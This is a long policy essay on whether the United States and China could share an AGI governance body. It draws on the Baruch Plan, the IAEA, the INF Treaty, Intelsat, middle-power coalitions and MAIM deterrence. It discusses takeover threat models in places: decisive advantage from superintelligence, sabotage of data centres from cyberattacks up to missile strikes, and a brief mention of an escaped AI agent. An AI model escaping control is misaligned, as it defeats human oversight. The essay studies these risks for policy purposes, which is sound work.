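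Computers can check AI work without showing it to anyone. Cold War negotiators needed a purpose-built sensor to learn one fact about a missile, but inspectors could check many different facts about a training run by changing the software in a sealed data centre. The largest runs are also hard to hide, because they take months and need thousands of chips that only a few companies can make.

Private companies own most of the American sites, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites that play no part in national security. Companies also have a commercial reason to improve the technology, because their customers want to keep data private.

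The optimistic case is convincing for large training runs at declared commercial data centres. It is much weaker for military uses, because even a truthful answer about what a military model does may reveal a secret. It also does little to help find undeclared sites, since someone has to enter a suspicious building and find the chips before any machine can check them. If the building belongs to the army, inspectors face the same problem that UN inspectors faced at Saddam Hussein's palaces.

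The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the problem of exposing military secrets by having inspectors closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants, but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement could likewise leave military bases to spies and satellites, but only if its computing limit were so high that breaking it required a site visible from space. The strictest proposed limit is too low for that, because about 100 chips could break it in nine months, and they would fit in a room in any barracks.

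## In nuclear arms control, which came first, agreement or institution?

In January 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union helped found a UN commission on atomic energy before agreeing what it should do about the bomb, and it achieved nothing. In 1957, during the Cold War, they helped found the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which still inspects nuclear plants worldwide. Nuclear history can therefore support either side of the argument over whether rivals must cooperate before creating a shared institution, depending on the episode chosen and how much power the institution had.

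### The plan of 1946

Only the United States had atomic bombs when the General Assembly created the commission. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Soviet officials had surprised the Americans a month earlier by readily accepting the idea. Their one condition was that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, because they had a veto there.

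The United States still needed a plan to put before the commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that asked five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of a public power company, to draft it. The most influential consultant was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime bomb laboratory.

The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) explains why they gave up on it as the main safeguard. The early steps in making reactor fuel and bomb material are the same, so inspectors would have to guess a government's intentions. A 1972 congressional study published on GovInfo lists their other objections. A large force of foreign inspectors would cause friction everywhere. The inspectors would also need to know as much as the scientists they were watching, and few people with that knowledge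 would want to spend their careers as police.

The consultants proposed instead to take the dangerous work away from national governments. An Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Inspectors would no longer have to judge intentions, because any national plant of that kind would break the rules whatever its purpose. The Authority would also do its own research, so that no country could cheat with a method the Authority did not understand.

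The proposed AI consortium MAGIC would have a monopoly similar to the Authority's, but all in one place, whereas the Authority would have spread its plants among many countries. If the Authority's arrangement had collapsed and every government had seized the plants on its soil, none would have gained a large advantage, and the first seizure would have warned the others.

### Who would go first?

The report left most of the timetable to negotiators, requiring only that control of raw materials come first. It assured American readers that existing bomb plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition. If the plan broke down, the country would therefore be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons" (text reproduced by Atomic Archive), an advantage that Soviet readers could also see.

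President Harry Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier who wanted a plan of his own. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, say his changes made the plan more hawkish and friendlier to business. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies and demanded swift punishment of violators that no veto could block. In his speech of 14 June (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), he argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls and punishments were in operation.

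The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on atomic weapons, with all stocks destroyed within three months |
| Later steps | The Authority takes control in stages, and the United States gives up its bombs at the end | Governments work out how to ensure compliance |
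| Who takes the first big risk | The Soviet Union | The United States |
| Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process with little loss. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to show both before the game began.

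Suppose the plan had three stages before the United States gave up its bombs, and each had an 80% chance of leading to the next. After opening its territory to foreigners, the Soviet Union would have had only a 51% chance of seeing the United States give up its bombs. The sequence Gromyko proposed was just as unattractive to Washington, which would have had to destroy its bombs without being able to check that nobody else was building any. The American armed forces had discharged nearly 7 million soldiers by April 1946 and were relying on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe.

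Baruch put most of his effort into the veto, which mattered less. Acheson and Wallace both thought that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by war, whatever the Security Council decided. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he could no longer compromise on it. Negotiators could make the same mistake with an AI body by fighting over voting rules that neither the United States nor China would obey in a crisis.

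### Why the plan failed

The Soviet position softened a little. In July, Gromyko told the commission that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*. Cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that by November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted to answer American criticism by proposing permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, and that Joseph Stalin agreed.

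The offer did not reconcile the two plans. On 30 December the commission adopted its report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). But the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The talks dragged on until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

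Neither government had been counting on success. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In Washington, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost hope by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. Some Americans also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need 20 years, while two scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, estimated three or four, and it took four. A government that expects a long lead has little reason to trade it away, so the disputed estimates of China's lag in AI matter for diplomacy as well as for strategy.

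Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They think success would have required very different circumstances, such as similar military power in both countries or Stalin's death in 1945. They also warn that, because this is a single case, its outcome is weaker evidence than the details of how people behaved. One such detail, directly relevant to the precondition claim, is that the two rivals shared a functioning commission for almost four years, with a mandate, scientific staff and regular meetings, and it did not lead them to cooperate.

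### An agency for other countries' reactors

By 1953 both superpowers had nuclear weapons. That December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that they each give some nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it to peaceful projects. The United States had more material, so it could match any Soviet contribution and still have more left. It also hoped to win goodwill, sell reactors, and keep some control over what the buyers did with them.

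The Soviet Union first demanded a promise not to use nuclear weapons, and it pointed out that power reactors would produce bomb material too. The United States began drafting a statute with friendly countries anyway. The Soviet Union later joined the talks because it wanted a say in the rules and shared the American interest in having fewer nuclear powers. It particularly feared a West German bomb.

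Diplomats from 81 countries approved the IAEA's statute on 23 October 1956. Within two weeks, Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising in Hungary, and Britain and France had attacked Egypt. The statute still came into force the following July, so the IAEA did not depend on general trust among states.

The agency began with modest powers. It could inspect only what it had helped to supply or what governments asked it to inspect, and it had no authority over either superpower's weapons. It never became the large bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had imagined, because most countries preferred to buy directly from a supplier. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Members extended the rules to large reactors in 1964, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and fuel factories in 1968. The Soviet Union had sided with India and others who objected to strict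 checks, but began to support such checks in about 1963.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty then gave the agency a much larger job. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts, although they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, while every other member had to accept IAEA inspection of all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The five promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, but with no deadline. They did not have to admit inspectors, though all five later opened some civilian sites voluntarily.

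After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found that Iraq had been secretly working on a bomb, partly at a site they had visited for years but where they had seen only the buildings Iraq declared. In response, the agency's governing board approved a model agreement in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for traces of undeclared work. Each country decides whether to accept it.

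### Deals that needed no new body

The superpowers reached their next two agreements after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought them close to nuclear war. During the crisis, Washington needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's most important messages. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct link for written messages. They agreed only in 1971 to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. The hotline was useful without a list of reportable events because leaders could write whatever they needed to. The AI incident channel could also start without such a list, but a government might not realise that an escaped AI agent was worth reporting.

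In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were hard to tell apart from earthquakes. Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow would accept no more than three. Because the treaty banned only tests that each side could detect from outside, it needed no inspectors or organisation, and the negotiators finished in less than two weeks. Testing continued underground for decades. Countries signed a complete ban in 1996, but it has never come into force.

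The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each country's inspectors lived beside one of the other's missile factories, watched missiles being destroyed, and could visit other listed sites at short notice.

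The two countries used their own inspectors, with no world body involved, and set up a joint commission to settle disputes. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

| Case | Shared interest | Crisis | Limited agreement | Institution | Stronger powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
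| Baruch Plan | Avoiding an arms race, but weakly felt | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Only to hold talks | UN commission, 1946 | None |
| IAEA | Civilian nuclear power, fewer new nuclear states | No single one | Statute, 1956 | IAEA, 1957 | Inspection of more types of plant, 1961–68 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Fewer new nuclear states | China's first test, 1964 | Treaty, 1968 | The existing IAEA | Wider access from 1997, after Iraq |
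| Hotline | Avoiding accidental war | Cuba, 1962 | Direct link, 1963 | None | Duty to report accidents, 1971 |
| Test ban | Less fallout, fewer new nuclear states | Cuba, 1962 | Partial ban, 1963 | None | Full ban signed in 1996, not in force |
| INF Treaty | Fewer missiles aimed at Europe | Missile build-up of the early 1980s | Treaty, 1987 | Joint commission of the two countries | None; inspections ended in 2001 |

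The successful cases of nuclear arms control all began with a specific shared interest, and none required general trust. But the IAEA, the only worldwide institution among them, mainly inspected countries that had no nuclear weapons. When the superpowers finally agreed to destroy some of their missiles, they settled the terms first and then checked each other's compliance.

The claim that agreement must come first, one of the three meanings of "precondition" set out at the start, therefore fits a body with power over the rivals' own programmes. The IAEA's history supports the more gradual view, in which a modest institution and wider agreements strengthen each other. If its inspectorate had not already been at work, the drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have had to create one. But the agency took 40 years to get from its statute to the wider inspections of 1997, and it has never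 gained authority over the American or Russian arsenals.

In an AI agency built on this model, the United States and China would jointly keep dangerous systems away from everyone else. They may well share an interest in doing that, especially where terrorists are concerned. But the agency would not cover most of the danger that a shared AGI body is supposed to control, which comes from those two countries' own models.

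### How far the comparison holds

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan relied on the fact that only uranium and thorium could supply the material for a bomb. Computer chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. A large training run needs thousands of them, whereas the IAEA assumes that about eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb. Chips also wear out within years, while plutonium lasts for millennia, so a hidden stock of chips would not be a permanent threat.

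But the eight-kilogram figure has barely changed in decades, whereas the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. Inspectors also know that nobody has built a bomb with the plutonium if they can account for every gram, but they can't rule out that someone is running a stolen model even if they account for every chip.

Private ownership of AI makes it harder for governments to keep their promises. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled and funded early nuclear work, while companies lead in AI and would probably keep advancing the science whatever governments did. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put fissile material in the United States under government ownership and gave any future international agreement precedence over the act. An American president who signed an AI treaty today would have no comparable control over the companies' chips and models.

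AI also has far more civilian value than nuclear technology had in 1946. This gives an AI body more to offer in return for inspection, as the IAEA offered help with reactors, but it also means countries would give up more under any ban. The line between safe and dangerous uses may also move. The 1946 report relied partly on "denatured" nuclear fuel that supposedly could not be turned into a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe say such fuel is technically impossible. A treaty that declared some class of AI models permanently safe could contain a similar error.

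The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be what rivals gain by continuing to race. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gets little extra security from another thousand warheads, so it gives up little by accepting a limit. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful. If there isn't one, even equally matched rivals will still give up something valuable by accepting limits on AI.

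Some differences favour agreement on AI. China already has strong models of its own, so the United States and China are closer to the American and Soviet position in 1957, when both sides had nuclear weapons, than to that of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also thought that today's powers know more about each other and have less opposed interests than Truman and Stalin did, but they wrote in 2021, before the broad American controls on chip sales to China. The advantage would disappear if one country were about to gain a decisive lead through superintelligence.

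Baker and colleagues defend the comparison, arguing that the history of arms control shows that extreme shared risks can bring even rivals to cooperate. They suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of danger might have the same effect as the Cuban crisis. The events of 1946 are a reason for caution, because the destruction of two cities did not produce an agreement. Cuba was different because both governments had come close to disaster and each knew that the other had too. An AI accident that harmed only one of two rivals, or that each blamed on the other, might make them less willing to cooperate.

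*Cold War to Code War*, by campaigners at ControlAI, also argues that AI agreements should draw on nuclear history, including the strategic arms talks that began in 1969. It treats the loss of sovereignty in arms control as largely symbolic. That fits the dispute over the veto in the Baruch Plan well, but it doesn't fit inspections, which Soviet leaders thought could expose their weaknesses or help an enemy choose targets.

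In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the blogger Signore Galilei is unsure which lessons carry over to AI but suspects that partial, targeted enforcement is much more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The nuclear record supports that suspicion. It gives less support to the hope that partial measures will be enough, because the two superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads while those measures were in force. The IAEA was also not founded until 12 years after Hiroshima, which would be a very long time in AI.

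## Could a body start without one of the two leading powers?

Several proposals would not wait for the United States and China to agree. Under a coalition-first strategy, willing states would set up a body and try to bring in the missing power later. The United States could lead such a coalition, or middle powers such as Japan, Britain and the EU countries could form one and press both leading powers to join. Other proposals would start without an institution and have each power deter the other by threatening to sabotage its most dangerous AI projects. All these plans leave at least one country that can build frontier models not bound by any agreed rules, so their success depends heavily on how that country responds.

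### Can an institution create cooperation?

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the American political scientist Robert Keohane made the best-known case that a body could start without one of the leading powers. He asked whether rich countries would stop cooperating as the United States lost the economic dominance it had enjoyed after the Second World War. He thought they could continue, because the institutions they had founded since the war made agreements easier to reach and keep.

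In Keohane's account, institutions help by giving members information about one another's behaviour and standing rules, so that negotiators don't have to start afresh each time. They rarely force anyone to obey. Ten countries dealing with one another in pairs would need 45 agreements, whereas a shared body needs one. Better information can matter a great deal between rivals, because cooperating in the stag hunt described earlier requires less trust when each side is likely to catch a cheat in time.

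But Keohane assumed the governments already shared some interests, and he wrote mainly about the United States and its allies. One of his cases was the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, to share supplies in an emergency. He also thought institutions were easier to maintain than to create, and that a dominant power made creating them easier.

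Realists, who believe that states compete for security because nobody can protect them from one another, argue that governments also care who gains more. In 1988 Joseph Grieco expressed this as *U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *U* is the value a state puts on a deal, *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how much it minds its partner gaining more. If an AI agreement gave the United States a gain of 2 and China a gain of 4, the United States would value it at 2 − 2*k*. It would refuse if *k* were above 1, even though the agreement would leave it better off.

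John Mearsheimer went further in 1994, arguing that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power and have little effect of their own. Keohane and Lisa Martin replied the next year that institutions can also help states see how the gains are divided, which may ease the fear Grieco described.

*k* is presumably low between the United States and the Netherlands, and high between the United States and China where military power is at stake. Keohane's argument therefore better explains why a coalition of allies could work than why a rival would join it.

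### A coalition led by the United States

The most detailed plan for such a coalition is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded in 1964 to run a global satellite network.

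Intelsat gave each member votes according to its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and a cap on newcomers' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. On 14 kinds of important decision, however, it also needed 12.5% from other members, which it could not get without some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could only delay these decisions. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

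European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they knew they lacked the technology. By joining Intelsat, they got access to its inventions, a return on their investment and the chance to bid for contracts. They also got a promise to renegotiate, which mattered because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Talks on permanent terms began in 1969, and the new agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American share of the votes at 40% and took control of operations away from COMSAT, the American company that had managed the system from the start.

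The United States had kept the original talks out of the UN, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would stall them. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. According to Forethought, Intersputnik stayed small, and the Soviet Union had never had much need for an international network because most of its long-distance traffic was domestic. China joined Intelsat in 1977, and the Soviet Union joined in 1991.

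Nobody was in danger while they stayed out, because two satellite networks can operate side by side. A second AGI project would be far more worrying, both to a coalition that wanted to go slowly and to a rival that feared the coalition would win.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the model into a tentative draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join. The body would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and its members would need permission for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban such a project and cap training runs at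 a thousandth of that threshold.

The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. The other founders would hold 15%, countries in good standing would get 10%, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If China bought every vote for sale, it would have about a quarter of the total, too few to block a major decision, which takes more than a third. China could therefore be the second-largest shareholder and still lose every vote on which the United States and its allies agreed.

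Countries that stayed out of the project but didn't train frontier models would get cheap access to some of its AI, a share of its profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that stayed out and kept building frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

These inducements may not be enough for China. The coalition would openly be building AGI, and in the earlier payoff table, when its rival races, China gets 2 by racing too and 0 by holding back. Even if the promised benefits raised the value of holding back to 4, China would need to be more than 50% confident that the coalition would keep its promises once it had AGI and no longer needed China's restraint.

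*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls the danger "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival, and warns that adversaries who fear this may be tempted into preventive conflict. As safeguards against such a takeover, Forethought's draft would let every founder's leaders shut down the data centres, half of which would be outside the United States, and give each founder part of the encrypted model weights. But these safeguards mainly protect the allies, because Beijing could not shut down the data centres itself and would have to trust countries that depend on American military protection.

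The plan could also speed up the race. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that AGI would arrive sooner, in exchange for a lead long enough to let the project slow down at dangerous moments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, a Western project of this size might give it a reason to start racing.

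The allies would also be taking a risk. The draft puts off permanent terms for up to five years after AGI arrives, or until 2045 if that comes first. Intelsat's members improved their position in 1973 because American dominance was fading. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence if AI makes it more dominant, and by then the allies might have little left to bargain with.

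### A coalition of middle powers

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued that democratic middle powers could work together against the breakdown of the world order. Emerson (2026), in *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity*, thinks the EU would have to play a major part. Neither made a proposal about AI, but others have suggested how such countries could use their markets, chip industries or research to influence it.

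The least confrontational suggestion is to bargain with Washington. In an essay on middle powers, Forethought argues that they should use the United States' need for their help in beating China as leverage. In its 2026 draft, they would agree on a position first and then negotiate as a group, much as the Europeans did over Intelsat. They could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, sell to China instead, close their markets to American AI or forbid their citizens to work on it. This might win them a real say in an American project, but a coalition that bargains by offering help against China is unlikely to bring China in.

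Middle powers could also build frontier AI together, as European countries jointly built Airbus to compete with Boeing. But Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could approach that amount. Even $50 billion a year, far more than the low billions of a typical national project, would be about 7% of the companies' spending. The paper recommends that middle powers concentrate instead on critical and regulated uses, where security and control matter more than cost. That could make them less dependent on either leader, but it would not give them a frontier project to trade away.

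The most ambitious plan is a draft agreement under which middle powers would try to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from developing superintelligence. Members would stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside a system of verified limits, and stop buying their AI services. If an outsider moved closer to superintelligence, members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, arguing that such research is as dangerous as an armed attack.

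The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. The EU and India together would roughly meet both conditions. Their territory would include the Dutch company ASML, but not the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that use its machines.

The coalition could cut off new chips if just one irreplaceable supplier held firm, but Washington would then know which government to pressure. Critics of the plan say the United States could offer each member a separate deal or threaten it alone, so the first to defect might do best. Its drafters suggest heavy penalties for defectors, but these would help only if the remaining members were willing to impose them on a friend while under American pressure themselves. The two leaders could also keep using the chips they already own during an embargo.

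Its drafters admit that the plan depends on acting early. A government that expected superintelligence within a year might accept almost any temporary loss of trade. One advantage over an American coalition is that the plan would treat the United States and China alike. If one of them joined, it could add to the pressure on the other. China might find joining attractive while it is behind, because the coalition would first restrain the United States, but Washington would then probably see the coalition as a Chinese instrument.

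The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty, argues that limits on AI can work without every country joining if the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. That is a good reason to start before every small state has joined. The argument is weaker for starting without China, which makes some of its own chips, and it hardly applies to a coalition without the United States, where most AI chips are.

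### Deterrence in place of a body

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that the great powers are already close to deterring one another from trying to dominate through AI, a condition it calls mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state with sole control of superintelligence might dominate every other state, and its rivals could not rely on a promise that it wouldn't. Frontier AI depends on a few huge data centres that are hard to hide and easy to damage. A rival would therefore sabotage any project that looked like a bid for dominance, and a government that expected this would not attempt one.

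Sabotage could start with cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then move on to covert damage to cables or power supplies and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Proposed safeguards include telling rivals in advance how the responses would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and opening them to some outside scrutiny.

Despite its name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. Tan shows that a nuclear first strike becomes less attractive as the threatened retaliation gets worse. If launching a strike means a loss of 1, failure means a further loss of 100, and the strike has a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth more than 102 to justify it. If failure means a loss of 200, the prize must be worth more than 202. A country that has lost a race to AGI may have no means of retaliating, which would remove this restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in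 *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM never relied on retaliation, because the sabotage comes before the project succeeds. MAIM therefore depends on detecting the project in time.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) doubts that spies could reliably track a rival's progress toward superintelligence. Chips and data centres are visible, but a new algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. A government could also mistake a large stock of chips for a bid for superintelligence when the owner was only expanding a cloud service. Spying to monitor a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its technology.

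False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is a genuine bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies flag 90% of the genuine bids but also 10% of the other projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be genuine bids, so a government that attacked every flagged project would mostly be attacking ordinary businesses.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose that sabotage should be provoked by what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. They expect this dangerous stage to last for months or years, long enough to respond, and think inspections could improve intelligence gathering.

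MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that such a line comes very late, leaves little margin for error and is almost impossible to see from abroad. Companies automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear point at which a rival could say they had crossed it. MIRI also finds the case for transparency circular. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat.

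Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. A small act of sabotage could also serve as a warning. The argument is convincing for events that everyone can see, such as a national blackout, but less convincing for research inside a company's data centre, where the two governments might disagree about what had happened and what it meant.

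Sabotage may also achieve too little. After an attack, developers can restore the last good copy of their model. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, slowing but never stopping them. To do more, a government would have to threaten things other than AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

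Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who regard deterrence as promising, agree that it would slow AI rather than halt it. They warn that if developers made their projects resistant to cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would be left to deter them. MAIM therefore works best when data centres are somewhat vulnerable, but this vulnerability also makes theft easier. Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, and that clear warnings would at least make an attack less likely to come as a surprise.

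Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks it is 60% likely to carry out sabotage that sets the American effort back by at least six months. If that happens, he thinks the United States is 60% likely to back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's guesses, and he notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

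Six months is also about how far China trails the United States on most estimates. An attack that delayed the United States that long could wipe out its lead, so Washington might mistake a defensive act for an attempt to win the race. Delaney suggests China would have a better chance of a settlement if it offered to restrain itself as well. The two countries would then need a way to check each other's promises, which is how Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to cooperation.

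### When would a partial arrangement help?

The ratings in this table are judgements, and they assume that each plan is carried out roughly as its supporters describe.

| Route | Speed | Coverage at the start | Effect on the race | Chance that the outsider joins later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-led coalition | Fast if Washington wants it; Intelsat took two years to set up | Most frontier developers and chips, but not China's | Less competition among members, probably more with China | Low if the aim is to win, higher if members limit themselves |
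| Middle-power coalition | Slow, because it needs many members to have much influence | Important suppliers and markets, but neither leader's laboratories | Small at first, larger if suppliers resist pressure | Low for either leader alone, better if both face the same terms |
| Mutual sabotage | Immediate, since it needs no treaty | Any project that a rival can find and reach | Slows it, at some risk of war | Nothing to join, though a crisis could lead to talks |

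The American coalition is the most likely to become a working body soon, but its effect on a later shared body depends on what its members do. If the United States let Dutch and Japanese inspectors check that it was keeping to a limit on its own training runs, China would see it accept a real restriction, and engineers would learn which inspection methods worked. If the members instead pooled their money for a larger training run, China would conclude that it had to speed up its own AI development.

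A coalition is also more likely to stay closed if its members profit from the outsider's absence. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a committee called COCOM to keep advanced technology from the communist countries. It never admitted the Soviet Union, which it was created to exclude, and it closed in 1994. A successor that included Russia began work in 1996, after the rivalry had eased. Investors in an AGI monopoly would have a similar reason to keep others out.

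The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a more hopeful example. Its members accepted the limits themselves and restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after the members agreed to help pay poorer countries' costs. The trade restrictions and the funding worked together, but substitutes for the chemicals were available, and no country expected to gain world dominance by producing more of them.

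MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) points out that former enemies have joined defensive alliances when they faced an urgent common threat. This is consistent with realism, since a state that fears a third party more than its rival has less reason to worry about the rival's gains. For AI to have the same effect, Washington and Beijing would both have to see an uncontrolled superintelligence as a greater threat than each other. A coalition could encourage this view by sharing evidence of the danger with China from the start, but could undermine it if it treated that evidence as a military secret.

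The longer separate bodies develop, the harder it may be to combine them. WAICO is already taking shape without the United States. If an American coalition adopted different tests and reporting rules, companies and officials on each side would have reasons to defend their own. Intelsat could wait 27 years for the Soviet Union to join, but an AGI body could not wait that long for China, because China's membership would be much less useful if one side had already built the system the body was meant to control.

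## What terms would keep rivals in the body?

Two governments can both want a shared body and still fail to found one, because each would rather have it on its own terms. Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states must agree on one of many possible deals before they can enforce it. The stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma described earlier leave out that choice, because they include only one form of mutual restraint. A real AI agreement could set its limits high or low, and either choice would suit one country better than the other.

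### Why bargaining can delay a deal

In Fearon's model, two states choose between two deals. Each prefers either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Both hold out, though delay harms them both, until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each can cheat for a while before the other notices.

If the states expect to deal with each other for a long time, they have less reason to cheat but more reason to hold out for better terms, because whoever gets the better deal will benefit from it for longer. In one of Fearon's examples, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and both states discount future benefits by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. If they discount by only 5%, that chance falls to 39%, and the average wait rises from one year to two.

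An AGI agreement might last for decades, which gives both governments a reason to hold out for better terms. But Fearon also finds that states settle sooner when delay harms them or when they have little time left to enjoy the benefits. The approach of AGI could therefore speed up the bargaining while weakening the threat of later retaliation that would enforce the agreement.

Fearon's main example is the early Cold War. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". Fearon takes this to mean that Washington found the arms race costly but expected to outlast Moscow and get better terms. He also cites research by Matthew Evangelista, who thought most American officials preferred the race to any agreement they could imagine. Today, an American government holding out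 for better terms might settle if China offered more, but one that preferred racing would not. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" is consistent with either position.

Fearon's model may also explain why governments sometimes make only vague promises. If they think nobody could enforce a detailed agreement, they have no reason to bargain seriously over one. The undefined "joint guardrails" may therefore reflect doubts about verification as much as a lack of interest.

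### What happens when the balance of power shifts?

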